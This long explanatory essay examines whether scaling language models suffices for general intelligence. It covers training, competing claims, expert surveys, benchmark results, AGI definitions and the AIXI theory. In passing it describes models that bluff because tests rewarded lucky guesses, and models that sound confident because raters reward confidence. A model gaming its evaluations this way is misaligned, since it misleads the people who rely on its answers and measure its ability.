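# Does general intelligence need more than scale?

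## What does the claim say, and what would count against it?

General intelligence is the ability to do well across a very wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones, and a machine that has it is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions differ on whether breadth, speed of learning or inner mechanism matters most. The current argument about how to build such a machine is largely about large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because these have kept improving as their developers spent more on them. Some researchers hold that language models are already generally intelligent, and that they fall short of people mainly because of limited computing power and memory and because of what their developers reward. Others hold that human-level thought depends on a kind of processing or learning that these models lack, and that larger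 models will lack it too. In this dispute, scale means the computation, data and model size that go into training, plus the computation a model uses when it answers.

### Training and running a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. Most current models use a design called the transformer, in which the computation for each token passes through a stack of layers in order. The number of layers is the same whether the next token is easy or hard to predict.

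Training starts from random weights. A program feeds the model passages from an enormous collection of text and compares its probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right one. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The program then works out how the penalty would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers it. Repeating this over trillions of tokens is called pretraining. The model comes to encode whatever helps prediction, including the rules of grammar and the capital of Peru, without anyone writing them in. The average penalty falls in a regular way as scale grows, which researchers express as scaling laws.

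Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, so developers train it further to answer questions well, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several attempts, the attempts are scored, and the weights shift so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The scores can come from people or from a program that checks whether a sum is right or whether computer code passes its tests. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) describes feedback from thousands of human raters as part of current practice, and the cost of those raters as a major bottleneck. An incentive is whatever selects what a model is trained to do, whether that is the training objective, the way tests award marks, or a company's commercial reasons for training one skill and not another.

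After training, the weights stay fixed, whatever a user types. The model produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again. It can draw only on what it learned in training and on the text in its context window, which is limited in length and serves as its working memory. When the conversation ends, that memory is lost unless other software saves it.

Recent models also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This gives them more steps of computation and a place to keep partial results. A model with 100 layers that answers immediately can use 100 layers of computation. If it first writes 1,000 tokens, it can use up to 100,000 layers in sequence. Engineers can also surround the model with software, called scaffolding, that lets it search documents, run a calculator or keep a file of notes.

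### Four claims, and how they come apart

The resource-limit view is really a bundle:

- (a) Current systems are already generally intelligent.
- (b) Where they fall short of people, the main causes are too little compute, memory and data.
- (c) The rest of the shortfall comes from incentives.
- (d) Reaching human level requires no new kind of mechanism.

Claim (a) is about what exists now, and is the thesis of the 2026 Nature commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* A researcher can accept (a) but reject (d). They might agree that a system that writes software, explains contract law and proves theorems is general by any fair standard, but still doubt that it could ever replace a colleague of twenty years, because it cannot keep learning on the job.

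The reverse combination is at least as common. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, describes "scaling maximalists" who expect more compute and minor improvements to present designs to produce AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. They accept (d), but if AGI is still some years off, they reject (a). DeepMind researchers stated an early version of this position in 2022. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of agent-based systems, quotes them as expecting that scaling up data, compute and parameters would yield an agent capable of many tasks and quick to adapt to more.

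Claims (b) and (c) are harder to separate from (d). If resources and incentives explain the entire shortfall, there is nothing left for a missing mechanism to explain, so anyone who rejects (d) must also reject (b) or (c). But (b) and (c) call for different remedies. The pseudonymous writer porby has argued that models fail at some tasks because they have too few steps to do them, and the remedy for that is more steps. A model that bluffs because its tests rewarded lucky guesses, however, may bluff just as often when it is ten times larger.

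The missing-mechanism view also varies in strength. Its strong form holds that no amount of scale will bring the present kind of system to human level. *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* argues this for vision. It claims that AI models cannot learn from video the way language models learn from text, and that more compute or data will not help because they lack neither. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the general case. In Sarma and colleagues' summary, LeCun thinks language models that work token by token cannot reach human level because they lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the capacity to plan. Sarma and colleagues also record a more drastic variant, in which present systems could not even invent the design that would replace them, so people would have to.

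The weak form accepts that scale alone might eventually produce general intelligence, but objects that this would take too many resources. *Position* comes close to this view. It accepts that scaling works but argues that each further increase brings less improvement, and that the effort should go into systems of agents. The weak form shows that (d) is ambiguous. If "requires" means "could not be done otherwise with any amount of resources", a defender of the weak form can accept (d). The two sides disagree only if (d) says that no new mechanism is needed to reach human level with the computers and data that people could actually assemble.

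### Raising the resources and leaving the design alone

If a developer used the same design and training recipe at one, ten and a hundred times the scale, everyone would expect the prediction penalty to fall and scores on ordinary tests to rise. Sarma and colleagues make this observation and conclude that the informative evidence comes from tasks unlike anything in the training data, reasoning about causes, and long problems with many steps.

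On those tasks, the resource-limit view predicts that the gap to human performance keeps narrowing. It also predicts that each failure disappears once the shortage behind it is removed, so a longer context window should stop a model from losing track of a long document. An error that stayed just as frequent across the hundredfold increase, with no incentive favouring it, would count against the view. The strong missing-mechanism view predicts that performance on unfamiliar tasks levels off below the human standard, and it would be refuted if a fixed design rose past the predicted plateau. The weak view predicts that performance keeps improving but each gain takes more resources, while some other design reaches the same scores with a small fraction of them. This view would be much weaker if the other design's advantage shrank as both were scaled up.

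Each side can explain away evidence against it. A defender of the resource-limit view can blame incentives for any failure that survives more compute, which makes (c) hard to refute and rather uninformative unless someone tests it by changing only the reward. Someone who thinks a mechanism is missing can dismiss any success as a blend of things the model had already seen. Sarma and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to design tests that distinguish such blending from real generalisation.

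A greater difficulty is that developers seldom test scale by itself. They change the size, the training and the surrounding software together, because they want a better product. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that about half of the company's effort goes into scaling, according to *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a blog post on whether the field already has all the ideas it needs. The post counts tool use and reasoning models, which developers train to produce long chains of thought, as major new advances since GPT-4. It raises the question of where the field would be if people had decided then that nothing else was needed. Someone who thinks scale is enough can describe reasoning models as the old transformer with more computation per answer.

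The problem goes beyond labels, as an example shows. Imagine a person who wakes each morning with a good education but no memory of anything since it ended. They can do excellent work within a day, but they can't finish a project that takes longer, because each morning it is new to them. If they write down what they did in a notebook each evening and read it the next morning, they can finish longer projects, though slowly.

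The notebook can correctly be described as either a resource or a mechanism. It seems like a resource because it is only paper, and the person's brain works exactly as before. But it also lets the person carry information from one day to the next, which they could not do without it, however quickly they thought, and that makes it a mechanism. The language model's case is similar. Its weights correspond to the person's education, its context window to the day, and a file of saved notes to the notebook.

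A more useful question is what happens as the notebook grows. After three years it has thousands of pages, and reading it takes until the evening. A faster reader or a good index would help, but some of what a person learns on a job is hard to put into words, such as the feel for when a colleague's estimate is too hopeful. If the notebook keeps helping in proportion to its size and the reader's speed, the resource-limit view is a good description of the person's problem. If it stops helping at a level that other people pass in their first year, the person lacks something that happens to other people overnight, and more paper will not replace it. A workable convention is to count a change as a resource when it supplies more of something the system already has and can already use, and as a mechanism when the system must first acquire a new operation. By this convention, the first notebook is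 a borderline case and the second is clearly a resource.

### What researchers thought in 2025, and what happened next

The most frequently cited figure in this debate comes from AAAI's March 2025 report, in which 76% of survey respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Fortune (2025) took the result as support for LeCun's remark that merely scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI.

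The survey result is weaker support than it looks. The question concerned (d), not (a), and respondents could have answered "unlikely" because they expected a hard ceiling, because of cost, or because they took "current approaches" to exclude whatever the laboratories would try next. Respondents who answered "unlikely" could also still believe that AGI was within reach. In another survey of researchers, which Tech Brew (2025) reported in April, 51% agreed that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed.

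Of AAAI's 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of the leading laboratories. Although explosive growth is a separate, related question, this suggests that a mostly academic sample would lean towards doubt. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied systems, so the 76% may describe fewer than 475 people, although Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* gives it as a share of all respondents.

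In a less famous result from the same survey, 61.8% of those who answered on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic of the older kind. This result is more informative about what the doubters had in mind. They thought a specific mechanism was missing, and later events can test that.

The nearest later survey, Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), covers when AGI might arrive, but not scaling. It reports answers from April and May 2026 and uses a demanding definition of AGI: a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would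 agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050.

The same experts forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that AI experts also underestimated progress across 18 months of forecasts, and that superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, underestimated it even more. Todd attributes the progress to continued gains from pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation at answer time and agent scaffolding.

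The sharpest test came from mathematics. In August and September 2025, 277 experts in an earlier round of the same panel, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. The median expert gave that a 60% chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Some of the doubters argued that the current paradigm "fundamentally cannot" do advanced mathematics and that new architectures would be needed first. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the proof first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

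That refutes the doubters' argument about mathematics, at least if "the current paradigm" means language models with reinforcement learning and tools. It is much less decisive about whether scale was enough. Reinforcement learning and scaffolding changed along with size, and Lean is the kind of formal system that the 61.8% thought necessary, though it checks the model's work from outside. So a respondent who answered "unlikely" in March 2025, meaning that only making that month's models larger would not be enough, could still be right.

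## Do today's AI systems already count as generally intelligent?

Claim (a), that current systems are already generally intelligent, is about what the systems can do, so its truth doesn't depend on what would improve them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued for it in the magazine Noema in 2023, based on that year's language models. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen defended it more fully in the Nature commentary of February 2026.

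### The argument from behaviour

The argument has four premises:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence is enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. It does not require perfection, mastery of every subject or a human way of thinking.
3. We credit other people with it because of how they behave, and we should judge machines by the same standard.
4. Current language models behave in ways that would settle the question for a person.

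Chen and colleagues assume the first premise and set aside the view that nobody is generally intelligent. They start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can ...", which commenters quote on the philosophy news site Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. They then refine it in a passage reproduced in Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), defining breadth as ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth as strong performance within them. A person clearly has enough of both and a pocket calculator clearly does not, and Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold between them would be arbitrary.

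The third premise is about fairness. We judge whether colleagues understand something by listening to what they say and watching how they solve problems, not by looking inside their heads, and no single test decides the matter.

For the fourth premise, Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson's account for their university. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy, the next includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. They concluded that leading models had reached the lower two tiers.

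The best-known evidence for the lowest tier comes from the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in a text conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had each judge chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then pick the person. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people online, and analysed 1,023 games. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, which shows that they were not simply guessing, since guessing would have given about 50%.

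GPT-4.5's 73% score depended on a prompt that told it to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who writes very short messages and doesn't know much about the world. The same model scored 36% when the prompt mostly just told it to convince the judge that it was human. Its intelligence can't have doubled between the two conditions, and the more successful prompt required it to hide most of its knowledge. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence, although they add that superficial tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the model had to seem more human than a real person in each game. The result supports the claim that models converse well, but the case for general intelligence has to come from the higher tiers.

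### Does the definition stay the same?

Chen and colleagues also answer common objections to calling today's models generally intelligent. They agree that models don't form independent goals and typically act only when a user starts a task, but deny that intelligence requires autonomy. The Oracle of Delphi would still be intelligent if it answered every question accurately and did nothing else. Models have no bodies, but people would call a brain in a vat or an alien that communicated by radio intelligent, and Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Models hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, but people also confidently assert false memories. Models need far more examples than a child does to learn, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

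Daniel Story, replying on Daily Nous, noticed that the definition shifts between these answers. Chen and colleagues first use human abilities as the standard, but they dismiss the demand as anthropocentric when critics point to abilities that involve the body. Story allows that the alien on the radio might be intelligent, but it would still fail the original definition because it lacks some core human abilities, such as motor control.

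The answer about bodies can be reasonably defended, because the definition is about cognitive tasks and a surgeon who loses the use of both hands still knows how to operate. This defense doesn't work for the answer about learning. Picking up an unfamiliar skill from a few examples is clearly a cognitive task, and people do it all the time. The chess example leaves this out because both players have finished learning. If they both took up a new game today, the faster learner would be the better player for most of the next ten years. Story's objection was aimed at the answer about bodies, but it is a stronger objection to the answer about learning.

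Chen and colleagues can instead rely on breadth and depth, which don't require a system to do almost everything that people do. Models then qualify much more easily, but the conclusion is weaker, because a system could be general in this sense and still be unable to learn a new job. *Turing cycles*, a blog post on the commentary, makes a similar point about the phrase "human-level intelligence", which it treats as covering a mix of related abilities. The answer to the question in the commentary's title is then yes in one sense and no in another.

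Will Conner, also on Daily Nous, thinks the argument from the Delphi example reaches its conclusion too quickly. Conner suggests that perhaps a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively, which an oracle can't do, however accurate its answers. Conner adds that the alien and the brain in the vat show at most that a disembodied thing can be intelligent, not that it can be generally intelligent. This is a fair criticism of the commentary, but experiments can test whether models can form goals in new situations.

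### Performance on tests and flexible competence

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dispute the fourth premise. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including new ones. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for example, defined intelligence in 2007 as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a broad range of environments. Benchmarks, the standard test problems developers use to compare models, are a poor guide to this competence because each one isolates a narrow skill and developers can train for it.

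There is good evidence that some AI systems have succeeded on problems partly because they had seen similar ones in training. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. It also describes how several models did much worse on simple arithmetic problems when researchers at Apple added irrelevant details, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. These are older models, but success is still stronger evidence of general intelligence when nobody could have prepared the model for the problems.

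ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into an unfamiliar game without telling it the rules or the aim, so the model has to discover both by acting and seeing what happens. Earlier in 2026, leading models failed almost completely. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. It also reviewed 160 replays alongside the models' reasoning, looking for where a model dropped a correct hypothesis or kept a wrong one.

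In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a post by the research and consulting firm Forrester, Astra wrote its own programming libraries during play to solve unfamiliar games.

These scores make the claim that current systems break down when they meet something new out of date, at least for self-contained problems with clear feedback. They also count against part of Conner's objection, because a player who doesn't know the aim of a game has to form goals to make progress, although someone else still has to start the game.

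The reply's remarks on mathematics are also out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted AI proofs of open problems posed by Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty. That objection does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude and Levent Alpoge proved in November. Mowshowitz describes their proof, which was checked by computer.

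Their claim that models depend on human scaffolding has held up better. The software that raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% let it keep hidden reasoning between requests and compress what it had already explored (吴, 2026, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, "What would it take for AGI to have really arrived?"). 吴 accepts both scores but thinks the lower one measures a model and the higher one an optimised system built around it. That distinction is right, and the size of the gain suggests that Astra was limited mostly by how much it could carry forward, and less by how well it could reason about what it saw.

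The critics are also right that ability on tests doesn't transfer evenly to ordinary work. 吴 reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles real office processes, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks. A person with that mathematical ability would rarely do so badly at office work. In 吴's explanation, Astra does best where the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but still often fails in long processes with vague aims.

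The economic evidence in the reply is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite task analyses from 2023, which came before reasoning models, and an estimate that AI-driven automation will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Most of the period that estimate covers is still to come. They also cite a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI. This could be because the models lack flexibility, or because firms take years to reorganise around a new technology. Neither the estimate nor the finding is much help in judging whether a system is general. Chen and colleagues point out that profitability may result from general intelligence but isn't part of its definition.

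More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models tended to answer confidently. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as a sign that different processes produce the same ratings. That may be right, but a model would behave the same way if it had learned to sound confident because raters reward confidence during training.

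### The lookup table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, thinks that passing every test anyone could devise would still not be enough for a model to count as generally intelligent. His example goes back to the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 described a machine with a stored reply for every sensible conversation up to a certain length. The machine finds the conversation so far in its list and prints the next line. It would pass a Turing test, but all the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the list.

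Maudlin concludes that intelligence is not simply a matter of behaviour, and then rejects the third premise. When a person answers well, part of our evidence is that we know a human brain produced the answer. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should stop trusting the glance after learning that many people have been making convincing imitations. This distrust would not be a bias against imitations. Similarly, Maudlin argues, we know that engineers built language models to produce humanlike text, so good text from a model is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same text from a person.

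The lookup table refutes any definition of intelligence purely in terms of outputs, but it is a much weaker objection to inferring intelligence from outputs. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point in a 100-word conversation, the table would need 10^100 entries, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A language model with a trillion weights has 10^12 numbers in which to store everything it has learned, so it can't be looking up whole conversations and must be working out its replies in some other way.

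Maudlin acknowledges the size of the lookup table but considers it irrelevant. In Maudlin's view, language models just prove that an unintelligent system with good outputs can be smaller than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the claim in dispute. Maudlin also says that behaviour is evidence for whatever best explains it. If so, ruling out the table matters, because it removes the main rival to intelligence as an explanation for good answers to new questions.

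Researchers can also examine how a model produces its answers. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, mentions induction heads. These parts of a transformer look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. This lets a model continue a pattern it had not seen before the prompt. Induction heads follow a simple procedure rather than retrieving a stored answer, though this is far short of general intelligence.

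Maudlin's argument about examinations is stronger. As The Yale Review points out, tests designed for people assume that the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet, so passing the bar exam is weaker evidence of a model's ability than of a law student's. Problems whose solutions the model could not have memorised should count for more, and knowing the model's history can strengthen the inference from its success to its ability. For example, Claude could not have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before November, because nobody had one.

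Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, takes the argument from origins further. We don't fully understand how human minds work, so we have no rival explanation for intelligent behaviour in people. We do know how language models work, because engineers designed them to predict tokens, and Vannacci thinks this explains their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. But the same reasoning would apply to people, and a complete explanation of the brain would not show that nobody was ever intelligent. We can also know that a model learned to predict tokens without knowing what it learned in order to predict them. Leon Bergen, whom Johnson quotes, concedes that researchers don't know why the systems they built are so capable.

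Salvaggio objects that the reasoning is circular, because engineers build language models to seem intelligent, so seeming intelligent can't be the test of whether they are. This is a good objection to the Turing test, especially when the model's prompt was written to fool the judges. It has little force when a result can succeed or fail regardless of what a reader thinks of it. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

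### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Gary Marcus, proposes a way to measure how close an AI system is to AGI. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. The measure uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of data on how scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth ten points, physical skills are excluded, and a total of 100 means AGI.

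| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

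Each ability's points are divided among narrower tasks. To test memory storage, an examiner might ask a system for the ending of a draft novel it read yesterday, or check whether it still follows a formatting rule from earlier in the week. Both models scored zero because neither keeps anything once a conversation is over. Developers partly compensate by giving models very long context windows. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

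They also warn that the total can mislead. For example, two imaginary systems might be scored out of 100 on each of ten abilities, with a pass mark of 60. System A scores 95 on nine abilities and 5 on the tenth, while System B scores 70 on all ten. Both pass on average, and A's 86 is well above B's 70. If the verdict depends on the weakest ability instead, B still passes with 70 but A fails with 5. GPT-5 has a similar gap in its real scores, with an average of 57 and a minimum of 0.

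Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, connects the two rules with a single formula. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and as p goes to minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. Fourati used a slightly earlier set of scores that put GPT-5 at 58. GPT-5's geometric mean was 16, and its harmonic mean, at p = −1, was 0. Averaging over every p from −1 to 1 gave 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4.

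These lower figures look more precise than they are. A single zero makes the true geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number, and the 16 depends on the number chosen. Small improvements in memory can also change the figures greatly. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 30 out of 100, its average would rise only from 57 to 60, but its minimum would rise from 0 to 30 and its true geometric mean from 0 to 54. Fourati prefers 24 partly because it is close to GPT-5's results on a difficult reasoning test, but that is weak support because the two scales measure different things.

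Which rule to use depends on what is being judged. The minimum is too strict a test of general intelligence because it fails people who obviously have it. Someone blind from birth, for example, would score close to zero on visual processing. David Duffy, on Daily Nous, compares language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe trouble forming new memories, and doesn't think such deficits rule out general intelligence. The minimum is often the better rule for judging what work a system can do, since a bad memory alone was enough to hold back the person with the notebook. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

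The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 2026 models have no official score there. GPT-5's score breakdown allows a rough estimate of how much Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 would add. GPT-5 lost three points on reasoning, two for discovering underlying rules and one for adapting to feedback, and ARC-AGI-3 demands both skills. Full marks on both would raise GPT-5's total from 57 to 60. Forrester notes that whatever Astra learns during a run disappears when the run ends, so Astra might still score zero on storing memories.

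### One model, several verdicts

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch of Astra on 3 September with "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a historical claim about a beginning rather than a report that Astra had passed some test, and settles on the term "proto-AGI". Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". ARC Prize, whose test had produced the most striking score, said it did not claim Astra was AGI.

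Much of this disagreement is about definitions. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A model that scores 41.4% on office processes is unlikely to meet that standard. Forrester had published its own criteria in 2025: learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It judged that Astra only just qualified as "competent AGI", the lowest of its four stages. It also accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. He had helped write the Hendrycks definition but was now appealing to ten requirements from a bet, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence.

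Astra is generally intelligent by the standard of breadth and depth, and Chen and colleagues had good grounds for saying the same of the leading models in February. This is also the better use of the term, because it doesn't deny general intelligence to a person with one severe deficit. But a system can meet this standard without keeping what it learns, and may need to be taught the same job again the next day.

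## Could unlimited computing power alone produce intelligence?

Astra may fail to keep what it learns because it has too little memory or because it lacks some mechanism. Knowing whether enough computing power could ever replace a clever mechanism would help in choosing between these explanations. Theorists have worked out the extreme case of a machine with unlimited speed and memory. In principle, such a machine could be intelligent with a very simple mechanism, but running that mechanism would take far more computing power than any real computer could provide.

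### A score across every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that is higher when things are going well for the agent. The agent's intelligence is

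Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule that turns the history so far into a next action.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

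Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, almost everyone who is asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth number is 58.

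The score ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does very well in one complicated environment and badly nearly everywhere else, so its score is tiny. A crude program that records which actions led to which rewards would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. The score depends only on results, not on how the agent works or how much time or energy it uses.

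### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−K). On each turn it updates the weights to fit what it has observed, considers every future that could follow from each possible action, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

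Suppose only two environments fit AIXI's observations so far, one with a 10-bit description and one with a 12-bit description. The shorter one has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. If pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and pressing the right button gives 0.5 in both, the expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.5 for right. Pressing left also reveals which environment AIXI is in, which may help it get more reward later. Because AIXI plans over whole futures, its choice takes that benefit into account, so it needs no separate rule for when to explore.

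AIXI has no built-in knowledge of language, space or other minds, but it would learn about them because they help predict rewards. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Legg and Hutter, points out that the fair comparison is therefore with a transformer and its training procedure, not with a trained model.

The argument assumes that a computer could simulate the world, at least probabilistically. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reject this kind of assumption in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that humans are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture, and that artificial general intelligence is therefore impossible. But acting well doesn't usually require an exact model. Pilots can land safely without predicting every gust, and people work together without being able to simulate one another.

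Nobody can build AIXI itself. To find K for an environment, a program would have to rule out every shorter description. Some of the shorter programs run for a very long time without finishing, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which will ever finish. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves the stronger result that no program can produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that is sure to settle on the right one. But it also shows that such guesses are possible for an agent whose expected reward is only slightly below the best. With unlimited time, a computer could therefore get as close to AIXI's performance as anyone wanted, although nobody could tell when its guesses had settled.

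Hutter's original paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), includes a version of its agent that a computer could run in a fixed time. The designer limits each program to l bits in length and a running time of t per turn. The agent first searches for programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward. On each turn it runs all of these and follows the one with the highest estimate. There are about 2^l programs to consider, so a turn takes about 2^l × t. If programs could be up to 100 bits long, or about 12 characters of text, and each ran for a microsecond, one turn would take about three million times the age of the universe.

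### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K has no value until someone chooses a reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two, but even a 50-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^50, or about a million billion. Legg and Hutter expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be small as long as the machine was simple, but conceded that nobody had found an elegant way to choose one.

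*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a reference machine that gives a large weight to one particular environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows a set routine, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. AIXI then sticks to the routine as long as it expects more than a very small reward from doing so, and never discovers that departing would not have ended its rewards. The routine can be any that a computer could follow, including doing nothing. AIXI built on one machine can therefore score close to the minimum when another machine sets the weights, and any computable agent can score close to the maximum on a machine chosen to suit it.

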